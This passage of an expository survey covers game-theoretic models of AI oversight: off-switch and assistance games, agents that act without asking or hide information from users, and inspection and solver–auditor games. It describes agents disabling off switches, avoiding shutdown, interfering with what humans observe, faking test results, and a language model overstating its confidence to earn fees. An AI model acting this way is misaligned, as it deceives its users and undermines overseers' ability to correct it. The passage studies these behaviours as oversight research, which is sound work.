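If the employee makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever decision is right, waiting is worth (1 − e) × 2.8 − e × 1.8 = 2.8 − 4.6e, which is better than acting if e is below about 39%. A more confident agent tolerates much less error. If it puts the chance that the folder is obsolete at 0.95, acting is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.1e, so it waits only if e is below about 7%. An agent that is certain of U waits only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

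They also analyse a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and who allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the agent's next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because the human's decisions respond to U. The second is what it would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The agent waits when it is unsure and the human is responsive, and it stops waiting as σ shrinks.

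The result also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results depend on this assumption. In the folder example with an employee who never errs, if each request reduces the payoff by 0.5, the agent with a 0.7 belief still asks, because its expected payoff is 2.3 with asking and 1 without. The agent with a 0.95 belief doesn't ask, because its expected payoff is 3.3 with asking and 3.5 without.

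An agent that learns will move from the first case towards the second. Each time the employee approves a similar deletion, the agent becomes more confident and another request becomes less valuable. This saves the employee's time if the agent's confidence is justified. But an agent whose model leaves out what the employee cares about can become just as confident and stop asking as early.

A designer cannot safely solve this problem by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the average payoff was highest when the agent's uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of available actions. They also point out that the off switch is the agent's only source of information in their model. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, gather information elsewhere and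 then decide for itself.

### Games in which only the human knows the reward

The off-switch game is a one-decision case of a wider class. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a stochastic game in which the human and the agent receive the same payoff R(s, a, o; θ), where θ describes what the human wants. Nature draws θ and the first state from a known distribution. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout, but both players see the current state and each other's actions. Later papers call these assistance games.

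The human's actions in such a game earn reward and also give the agent evidence about θ. In one example from the paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If θ = 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as a sign of a clear preference for paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.04 to inform the robot, and the pair's total rises by 3.16. So acting as though the robot were absent is not the best human policy in this game, even though standard methods for inferring goals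 from demonstrations assume that people act this way.

Team games with private observations are extremely hard to solve in general. The problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is easier because θ is the only private information. A hypothetical coordinator who sees the states and actions but not θ can direct both players. At each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the human a list with one action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator sees that action and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each θ.

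The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible parameters. Every pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator policy with the same value. Some optimal pair therefore depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ, not on the rest of the history. The reduced problem can still be large. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose at every step from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lists, each giving one human action for every value of θ.

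Real players have no coordinator. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well two players can do if they learn separately over T rounds. In each round the human sees a new preference and acts, and the agent responds after seeing only the human's action. With the paper's efficient algorithms, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The average shortfall from that level shrinks like T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that maps sequences of human actions to agent policies, halving it takes only four times as many.

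No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The positive result also requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm that rarely changes its policy. It assumes that the sequence of preferences does not depend on what the players do, so it does not cover people who change their minds because of what an AI system does.

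### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) was the first attempt to solve assistance games at scale. Earlier experiments used about ten possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ and is set in a version of the building game Minecraft. The human sees the plan of a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but the agent sees only the grid and what the human does. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

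PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. Early in training the agent had too little information about the plan to place blocks correctly, so it mostly learned to do nothing, and even the best version built only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One neural network predicts the block at each position, the human's next action and the value of the situation, and proposes actions. A search procedure adapted from the Go program AlphaZero uses these outputs to simulate possible futures and pick an action.

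The method also needs a model of the human. The researchers compared eight models. The two that only maximised reward imitated people poorly, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. For the final tests, the researchers chose a model that combined imitation of recorded human play with planning.

| Agent working with the simulated human | Human's building actions | Share of house built by agent |
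|---|---|---|
| none | 245 | – |
| trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real participants rated the AssistanceZero agent's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained agent and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone.

These results show that an agent can act well under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals. They are only indirect evidence about oversight, because the human couldn't veto the agent's actions or switch it off. The closest thing to a correction came when a participant broke one or two wrong blocks and the agent responded by removing the other blocks it had misplaced. The training method finds the agent's best reply to a fixed model of the human, so it doesn't test what happens when people change their behaviour in response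 to the agent.

In one variant, the researchers rewarded the agent only for its own blocks, which made learning slightly easier. They warn that this could be dangerous because the agent might gain by preventing the human from acting.

### When the agent also has private information

In the off-switch game, the human knows U and everything the agent knows. That is unrealistic when the agent has read thousands of lines of code that the user hasn't. Garber and colleagues keep the off-switch game's three options but give each player a private observation of the state. Both players know the rules and the probabilities, and they still share one payoff.

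In their file-deletion game, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The agent has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
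|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user learns nothing from the request and has to judge by the version alone. The average payoff is (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on version 2.0, so the user approves. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

In the optimal pair of policies, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. This raises the payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Running legacy code without asking sometimes fails, but a failure reduces the payoff by only 1, and the agent no longer loses the 3 it would miss if the uninformed user refused. The user can also now infer from a request that the code is modern.

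If the agent could attach one word to its request, "legacy" or "modern", the user could decide correctly in every case and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The agent would then have no reason to act alone. This is an instance of a general result in the paper: if the agent can send its whole observation, there is an optimal pair in which it always waits.

### Redundant observations

The general rule behind these cases is that the better informed player can make the decision. The agent's observation is redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond what the human has observed. Garber and colleagues prove that, when this is so, the agent always waits in at least one optimal pair of policies.

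If the agent's observation adds no information about the state to what the human has seen, leaving every decision to the human loses nothing. The human can imitate any pair of human and agent policies alone by randomly drawing a simulated agent observation, with the correct probabilities given what the human has seen, and then doing what the pair would have done. The imitation earns the same average payoff. The off-switch game meets this condition, which still holds if the human doesn't know the full state.

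The same proof works with the roles exchanged, but the result is less reassuring. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never waits. In these models, the agent has a reason to defer only while the human has relevant private knowledge. An agent that can predict its user's wishes and has read all the logs, for example, would learn nothing by asking.

### More information and less deference

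Informing the human does not always make the agent defer more, and neither does withholding information from the agent. Garber and colleagues show this with an example for each case. In the first, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

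A user who sees only the first digit of the version refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, where the average payoff is negative, and approves on 2.0. For type A code, waiting then yields a total of 3 over the three versions, while acting yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, so the agent waits. It also waits for type B code, and the average payoff is 6/6 = 1.

If the user can now see the full version number, they still refuse on 1.0 but approve on 1.1, where type B code is valuable. For type A code, waiting now yields −2 + 3 = 1 and acting still yields 2, so the agent runs it without asking. The average payoff rises to 8/6 = 4/3, and the agent asks half as often. If it still asked every time, the average would be 7/6.

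In the second counterexample, an agent fixes bugs for a programmer who is either a novice or an expert, and only the programmer knows which. When the agent can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it waits unless there are many. When it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only if there are few. Averaged over both kinds of programmer, acting is worthwhile in the merged category, so the agent no longer makes a request when there are "some" bugs. It now waits one third of the time instead of two thirds, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

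Extra communication can have the same effect if it is still too limited to convey everything. With no messages, an agent may do best by always waiting. With two possible messages, it may do better by waiting only in two rare situations, using the messages to tell the overseer which one has occurred, and acting alone in a third, common situation. Garber and colleagues' printed example does not quite prove this, because always waiting with a well-chosen message earns the same payoff of 39/4. Raising one entry in their payoff table from 1/(1 − 2p) to 1.5/(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of each rare situation, breaks the tie and makes the claim correct.

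More information or more messages never lower the payoff of the best pair of strategies, so how often the agent asks is a poor measure of how well it serves the human. Garber and colleagues argue that less asking can still be a concern because the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. An agent that maximizes that function could be avoiding shutdown in exactly the cases the function gets wrong.

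The reassuring result about payoffs also assumes that the human considers what a request reveals. A user who ignores this can do worse with more information. In one example, such a user learns enough to start refusing requests in a situation that looks bad on average, even though the agent would have asked only about the good cases, and the average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Tong's 2026 game extends the setting where both sides have private information to repeated review of proposals.

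### Rewarding the agent for waiting

In all these games the agent defers only when deferring improves the expected outcome. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead rewards deference directly. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, in descending order of weight: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, making only true statements, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

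Waiting scores +1, and acting alone or switching itself off scores −1. Acting alone therefore forfeits 2α₁, where α₁ is the weight on waiting. The most the agent could gain in return from truthfulness, low impact and the task is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, where B is the largest possible size of the task payoff. If

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

the agent always waits, whatever either player has observed and however often the human errs. In the file-deletion game, an agent of this kind would ask about legacy code as well as modern code. Nayebi's version of the game also allows messages, so the agent could truthfully report which code it has, and the pair could reach the payoff of 2.

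The guarantee also covers cases where the agent should not wait according to the off-switch game, so the self-driving car would defer to the toddler. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent that always waits can still do harm on average if the human approves the wrong things. To show that the human benefits, Nayebi also assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the available information suggests that stopping is better, and that stopping is not itself harmful on average.

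Nayebi states a weaker guarantee for tasks with many steps, including those in which the agent creates other agents. If the agent has learned each of the five scores with a small error and plans almost optimally, the probability that it violates any safety condition stays below a bound. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible, though an efficient randomised algorithm can check this over a fixed number of steps.

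*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. The human's message contains a shutdown command as well as preferences about the task, and the agent can block or cause its own shutdown. The paper requires, among other things, that preferences about the task and about shutdown be independent, so that success at the task gives no reason to want the shutdown switch pressed or left alone.

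### Interfering with what the human sees

A rule that scores the truth of the agent's statements does not cover information that the agent's actions keep from the human. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step assistance games in which each player has private observations and the agent's actions can affect what the human observes. An action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but given the human strictly more information.

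In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips. The agent knows which versions are incompatible with the user's other software, but it can influence the user only by hiding entries from the list. Both players receive 1 if the user installs a compatible version and 0 otherwise. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the agent hides the three incompatible versions, the user always succeeds. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference.

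A user who knows the agent's policy can still read the shortened list as a list of compatible versions, which is more useful than the original. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge the agent's whole policy in this way, rather than its single actions, some optimal pair of policies never interferes. Interference by single actions is also unnecessary if the agent has no private information or can send the human unlimited messages. The researchers doubt that unlimited messages would solve the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. A user who doesn't know the agent's policy cannot tell whether the agent removed the incompatible versions or the ones it would prefer the user not to install.

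Human error gives the agent a further reason to interfere, even when it knows nothing that the human doesn't. Suppose a user must choose between two command flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The agent can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which flag is better. The user makes more mistakes when the flags seem closer in value, following the same formula as in the off-switch game with β = 1. With the summary, the better flag has an expected value of 4, so the user chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user often errs when the better flag is worth only 1, and earns 3.86 on average. An agent that shares the user's payoff therefore withholds the manual.

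Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, in which the agent could hide some products from the human. When the agent had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average payoff. As the agent gained private information, hiding more products began to raise the average payoff. When the human chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four of the five products, leaving the human only one option.

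## When the overseer doubts a request for review

In the file-deletion game, the players' best outcome depended on the user inferring from a request that the code was modern. Real overseers may not infer that much from a request. Tong analyzes a contextual-bandit oversight game in which both players want the same thing, but the overseer does not treat a request as evidence.

### Private information on both sides

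In Tong's main example, a warehouse operator with no training in robotics oversees a wheeled robot arm that picks items from shelves. The robot proposes to fetch an item from the top shelf at high speed. It knows from its cameras and force sensors whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator cannot read the sensor data. Only the operator knows how much she values speed and how much she minds an accident. In a second version, a chief executive supervises a coding agent that has found a hidden fault in the company's login system.

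These two pieces of private information stay the same from round to round. In each round, both players see the proposal. The robot then chooses play or ask while the operator chooses trust or oversee, with the same effects as in Overman and Bayati's game. If a review takes place, the operator picks the correction after the request becomes visible. In Tong's main results, the operator's only correction is to stop the robot for that round. Both players receive the value of the outcome to the operator, minus c_ask if the robot asks and c_over if a review takes place.

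Tong leaves out physical state transitions to keep the mathematics manageable. If the game included them, a request would affect the later condition of the warehouse, the players' beliefs and their later chances to correct mistakes, and these effects interact so closely that the best policy has no simple formula. Leaving them out lets Tong solve a single round exactly. Beliefs still carry over from one round to the next, so a game of many rounds remains hard, and Tong solves only parts of it.

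### The warehouse example

The table lists each possible outcome of the retrieval, its value to the operator, and its probability when the bracket is unsound (hazardous) and when it is sound (clean).

| What the operator sees | Payoff | Probability if hazardous | Probability if clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1000 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Item dropped | −700 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Normal pick | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
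| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0 | 0.15 |

For a careful operator, a hazardous retrieval is worth 0.7 × (−1000) + 0.2 × (−700) = −840 on average, and a clean one is worth 0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430. Tong also allows for an unconcerned operator, who loses nothing from the retrieval whatever the state of the bracket.

Before the robot inspects the shelf, both players put the probability of a hazard at 0.30. The careful operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 from the retrieval and 0 from stopping it, so she trusts. The robot then finds that the bracket is about to give way, but it foresees that she will trust even if it asks. Since c_ask is 100, asking would only lower the expected payoff from −840 to −940. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking and most likely brings down the stack.

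The operator puts the probability of a hazard at 0.30, and she would want to stop the robot only if she put it above about 0.34. If q is her probability of a hazard, the retrieval is worth (1 − q) × 430 − q × 840 to her, which is negative when q is above 430/1270.

Now suppose both players understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is unsound. A request raises the careful operator's probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 1, and she stops the robot. The robot assigns a probability b = 0.5 to the operator being careful. In a hazardous round, a request prevents a loss of 840 with probability b and reduces the payoff by 100 either way, so it is worth making if b is above 100/840, or about 0.12. With b = 0.5, the request gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320, and because only 30% of rounds are hazardous, the average gain is 96 per round. A careful operator's average payoff rises from 49 to 271,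 while an unconcerned operator's falls by 30 because of requests that don't change her decision.

Write g for the payoff of a clean retrieval and h for the size of the harm from a hazardous one. The operator's threshold q\* and the team's threshold b\* are

q\* = (g + c_over) / (g + h) and b\* = c_ask / (h − c_over).

In the example, c_over is 0. The team's threshold does not depend on q, because once the overseer believes a request, no doubt remains about the current proposal. The prior affects only how often the team benefits.

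### The region of avoidable harm

The two thresholds mark out the cases in which the players suffer harm that they could have avoided:

b > b\* and q ≤ q\*.

In these cases, the operator is likely enough to be careful that a request for review would be worthwhile if she believed it, but her prior is so favourable that she reviews nothing. If the proposal is hazardous, the robot knows it and says nothing.

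The average loss in the warehouse is 320q per round when q is below 0.34. It grows as hazards become more common and peaks at about 108, when the operator is almost suspicious enough to review. Above 0.34, the loss drops to zero because the careful operator's prior alone leads her to oversee. The robot still asks only about hazards, so the players do as well as if she had believed the request.

### Learning from accidents

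If the game continues, the operator sees what happens when the robot goes ahead, and her belief changes. Tong measures belief by its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). Each outcome adds the logarithm of its probability under a hazard divided by its probability under a clean proposal. Let η be the average of this addition when the proposal really is hazardous, M the largest possible single addition, and L the distance in log-odds from the operator's starting belief to q\*. If the robot keeps making the same proposal, the expected number of rounds before the operator passes q\* lies between

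L/η and (L + M)/η.

The belief has to move a distance L at an average speed of η, and the last step can overshoot by at most M. The result requires that η be positive and that hazardous and clean proposals have the same set of possible outcomes.

The warehouse fails the second condition because a clean retrieval never topples the stack. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves the hazard, and even a normal pick, which is twice as likely under a hazard, raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 0.46. A single hazardous retrieval therefore takes her past 0.34 whatever its outcome, but it has an average payoff of −840.

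Subtler hazards take longer to learn about. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the only visible sign is a fault light, which comes on in 10% of hazardous rounds and 5% of clean ones, and that the threshold is still 0.34. An operator who starts at 0.30 needs between 9 and 42 rounds on average to reach it. One who starts at 0.05 needs between 110 and 144, and the robot carries out a hazardous action in every round. In a real warehouse, where damage lasts, the operator might have no chance to learn after the first accident.

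### Requests that the operator ignores at first

The robot can also teach the operator by asking for review before she is ready to respond. Here Tong assumes that she chooses before seeing the current request but understands afterwards what it meant. She lets the first hazardous retrieval go ahead and, if she is careful, stops every later one.

Tong compares a robot that asks in every hazardous round with one that never asks. Asking reduces the payoff by c_ask every time, and from the second round onwards it saves h − c_over with probability b. With a discount factor of γ, the total gain when the proposal is hazardous is

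(bγ(h − c_over) − c_ask) / (1 − γ),

which is positive if b is above b\*/γ. With γ = 0.9, the threshold in the warehouse rises from 0.12 to 0.13. With b = 0.5, the gain is 2,780.

A robot that never asks for review is a weak baseline. In the warehouse, the operator learns all she needs from one accident. A robot that stays silent in the first round and asks from the second would do better than one that asks from the start, because it avoids a request that has no effect. Early requests are more useful when the overseer learns slowly from outcomes, as with the fault light. Tong leaves open how the two ways of learning compare in general.

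Under the policy, the robot also keeps asking an unconcerned operator forever. It could do better by inferring that an operator who knows of the hazard and still lets the robot proceed must be unconcerned. If it then stopped asking after the second round, asking would be worthwhile for any b above about 0.03.

Tong's thresholds apply to two types of operator, two types of proposal and an operator who can only approve or stop. They also assume that the operator's type and the hazard are independent, which would be false if a company assigned its most careful operators to its worst-maintained racks. Tong proves that with more types, the players need not randomise in a single round, so a designer can find the best protocol by checking every combination of robot types that ask and operator types that review. For ten types of each, there are about a million combinations. Tong does not find the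 best policy over many rounds, which would combine both kinds of learning, or solve the version with physical states.

### Choosing before or after the request

The accident happens because the operator judges the proposal by her prior and ignores what a request would reveal. Having to choose before she sees the request does not cause the accident by itself. Her choice has no effect unless the robot asks, and she could reason in advance that the robot would ask only about a hazard, so she should choose oversee. The robot's policy of asking only about a hazard and the operator's policy of choosing oversee form an equilibrium even when the players choose simultaneously.

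Because c_over is 0 in the example, this operator is indifferent between trusting and overseeing, and Tong assumes that she trusts when indifferent. If she oversaw instead, the stack would still not be saved, because she would review the request, consult the same prior and let the retrieval go ahead. An operator who chose after receiving the request but ignored its meaning would do the same.

Seeing the request first can still help if it makes people more likely to draw the right inference. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, tested this with a voting game. A subject and two computers voted on the colour of a ball, which only the computers had seen, and the majority decided. If the ball was red, both computers voted red, so they could disagree only when it was blue. The subject's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, so the subject did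 best by always voting blue.

Among subjects who voted without seeing the computers' votes and received no feedback, 79% failed to work this out, compared with 22% of those who saw the votes first. Esponda and Vespa then gave the version with hidden votes to the people who had succeeded when they could see them, and 79% of them failed. The operator's problem has the same structure, since her choice matters only in an event that reveals the hazard. But the subjects knew the rule the computers used to vote, whereas an operator may not know under what conditions her robot asks for review.

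*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) builds this difference into a theory of equilibrium. Its players learn from actions they observe but neglect what hypothetical actions would reveal. Suppose the robot requests review only when there is a hazard. An operator who chooses in advance treats the request as unrelated to the state of the bracket, values the retrieval at +49 and trusts, as Tong's operator does. An operator who chooses after seeing the request infers the hazard and stops the robot. An older theory, cursed equilibrium, predicts the same mistake in both cases.

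If the robot has never asked for review, the operator has no earlier requests to learn from. She might suppose that an unexpected request reveals nothing about the bracket. Her probability of a hazard then stays at 0.30, she lets the retrieval go ahead, and the robot has no reason to start asking. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains a test for such beliefs, the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. It requires the receiver of an unexpected signal to attribute it only to senders who could gain by sending it. A robot with a sound bracket cannot gain, because it loses 100 by asking even if the operator lets it carry on. A robot with an unsound bracket gains 320 on average if a careful operator responds by stopping it. The operator should therefore conclude that the bracket is unsound, and the equilibrium in which the robot never asks fails the test whenever b is above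 b\*.

This argument works only if requesting review has some downside for the robot. Otherwise, a robot with a sound bracket would lose nothing by asking, and the operator could not rule out that the bracket was sound. The argument also requires the operator to be watching. If watching takes any effort and requests never come, she does better not to watch, and the robot again has no reason to ask. Wolitzky also mentions the Stiglitz critique, the objection that the criterion relies on an unspoken argument from the sender about how to interpret the signal, and that the model should include such arguments if players can make them.

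### How often a request has to be right

Tong suggests that designers make requests credible, or scarce enough to be informative. The robot in the model never raises a false alarm, so finding how scarce requests must be requires extending the model. If the robot always asks about hazards but also asks about some clean retrievals, the careful operator should stop it after a request only if at least 34% of requests concern real hazards.

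The team needs a higher standard. With b = 0.5, a correct request gains 320 on average and a false alarm loses 315, because the false alarm itself loses 100 and makes a careful operator give up a retrieval worth 430. About half of all requests must therefore concern real hazards before the team does better with requests than without them. If 30% of retrievals are hazardous, the robot can request review of about 44% of the clean ones without leaving the team worse off. If only 1% are hazardous, that limit falls to about 1% of the clean ones, so requests must be rare. They must also be more likely when there is a hazard, since a robot that asked at random once in a hundred retrievals would give the operator no information.

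Language models vary widely in how often their requests are justified. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) altered 300 coding and database tasks so that each had several gaps or contradictions that only a simulated human could resolve. For four leading models of spring 2026, 26% to 57% of questions addressed a real gap. The questions were requests for information rather than warnings, but an operator with the warehouse payoffs would be right to ignore requests that were correct 26% of the time. The models resolved only 14% to 61% of the gaps, so silence was poor evidence that nothing was wrong. A smaller model improved on both measures when the researchers rewarded it for asking well.

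The operator also has to know how readily her agent asks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and let them act or refer the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini referred half of its decisions when the accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano referred half when it was about 91%. A decision that GPT-5-nano refers may therefore have only a 9% chance of error, well below the warehouse operator's threshold of 34%, while one that GPT-5-mini refers is more likely to have a chance near one half.

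Training can make the meaning of a request more predictable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to calculate the expected cost of an error and refer the decision if that exceeded the cost of asking. When told the accuracy of the prediction, the model followed this rule almost perfectly, even on a dataset absent from its training. When it had to estimate the accuracy itself, it made the right choice about 84% of the time. An operator who knows such a rule can tell what a request means, provided that the agent's estimates are sound.

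### If the agent does not share the payoff

A request is good evidence in Tong's model because a robot that shares the operator's payoff has no reason to mislead her. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent reports high or low confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate. Some agents are honest and others care only about fees. Arghal and colleagues prove that in a two-period game, honest reporting by the fee-seeking agent is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

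When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that such reporting destroys 68% of what the user and agent could gain from delegation. The warehouse operator could avoid her whole loss by taking requests seriously, but with the fee-seeking agent, 71% of the loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain. The user cannot recover that information however well she understands the agent's incentives.

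## When the agent gains from misconduct: auditing games

Auditing games model conflicts like the one between the fee-seeking agent and its user. The agent gains from misconduct, and the overseer can discover it only by spending resources on a check. Unlike in the Oversight Game, the overseer can check even when the agent does not ask.

### The inspection game

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these models to work on arms control in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied them to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. The basic version is played once. Suppose a coding agent is supposed to test its code but could fake the results. The agent gains g by faking, but loses p if it fakes and the overseer inspects. The overseer loses k by inspecting and gains r by catching a fake. Assume that p is larger than g and that r is larger than k. The payoffs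 (agent, overseer) are as follows.

| | Overseer: inspect | Overseer: do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: fake** | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Agent: comply** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

If the agent always fakes, the overseer does best to inspect every time. The agent then does best to comply, which makes the inspections a waste. Once the overseer stops inspecting, the agent goes back to faking. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium both players randomise.

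If the agent fakes with probability x, an inspection gains the overseer xr − k on average. The overseer is willing to randomise only if this is zero, so x = k/r. If the overseer inspects with probability y, faking gains the agent g − yp on average, which must also be zero for the agent to randomise, so y = g/p. Each probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. A heavier penalty therefore lowers the rate of inspection but leaves the rate of misconduct at k/r.

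*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes how the political scientist George Tsebelis made the game famous. He used it to criticise analyses that treat the chance of getting caught as fixed, when it depends on how inspectors respond to the people they inspect.

### The solver–auditor game

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this reasoning to two language models, a solver and an auditor, that play a one-shot game for each prompt. The solver gives an aligned answer with probability p_align and otherwise a misaligned one, such as a persuasive answer that is wrong. The auditor sends the answer for a thorough check with probability p_audit.

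The solver receives r_M if a check finds the answer misaligned, and r_A otherwise. It also gains Ω from any misaligned answer, because earlier training may have rewarded answers that merely sound right. The auditor receives r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for sending an aligned one to be checked, and loses r_audit for every check.

Giving a misaligned answer instead of an aligned one changes the solver's expected payoff by Ω − p_audit(r_A − r_M). Requesting a check changes the auditor's by (1 − p_align)r_catch − p_align r_fp − r_audit. Setting both to zero gives the mixed equilibrium:

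p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M) and p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

With Ω = 0.5, r_A = 1 and r_M = −1, and with r_catch = 1, r_fp = 0.2 and r_audit = 0.1 for the auditor, the auditor checks 0.5/2 = 25% of answers, and 0.9/1.2 = 75% of answers are aligned. Tripling the penalty to r_M = −3 halves the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves the aligned share at 75%, a result known as the paradox of penalties. Because the auditor checks fewer answers, the share of all answers that are misaligned and escape a check rises from 18.75% to about 21.9%.

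The paradox holds only when the gap r_A − r_M exceeds Ω. If r_M were 0.6, the gap would be 0.4, which is less than Ω, and the solver would give misaligned answers even if the auditor checked everything. Penalties matter until the gap exceeds Ω, but after that the designer has to change the auditor's payoffs to get more aligned answers. Raising r_catch from 1 to 4 would increase the aligned share from 75% to about 93%, because the auditor would keep checking even when misconduct was rare.

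### Players who learn

Two learners may never reach the mixed equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari model the inspection game in a large population where people copy more successful peers. The misconduct rate x changes at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)(g − yp), and the inspection rate y changes at a rate proportional to y(1 − y)(rx − k). Misconduct rises while inspections are rare, inspections then rise in response, and the two rates circle the equilibrium without approaching it. Over a full cycle, misconduct still averages k/r and inspection g/p, so the paradox holds on average.

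In a small population, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and penalties matter again. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, both heavy penalties and light ones, only slightly larger than the gain from crime, tend to eliminate crime. The risk that crime takes over is greatest with intermediate penalties.

Their most striking result is that, with very few inspectors, the outcome depends on how much crime there is at the start. If crime starts below k/r, inspecting is not worthwhile, so the few inspectors soon all stop and crime takes over. If it starts above k/r, they all begin inspecting and crime dies out. A company with two reviewers and hundreds of agents could likewise end up with widespread misconduct if the agents behaved well at first. But its reviewers could decide to start checking again, whereas the model's inspectors cannot, because nobody can copy a strategy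 that has died out.

### Changing the rewards during training

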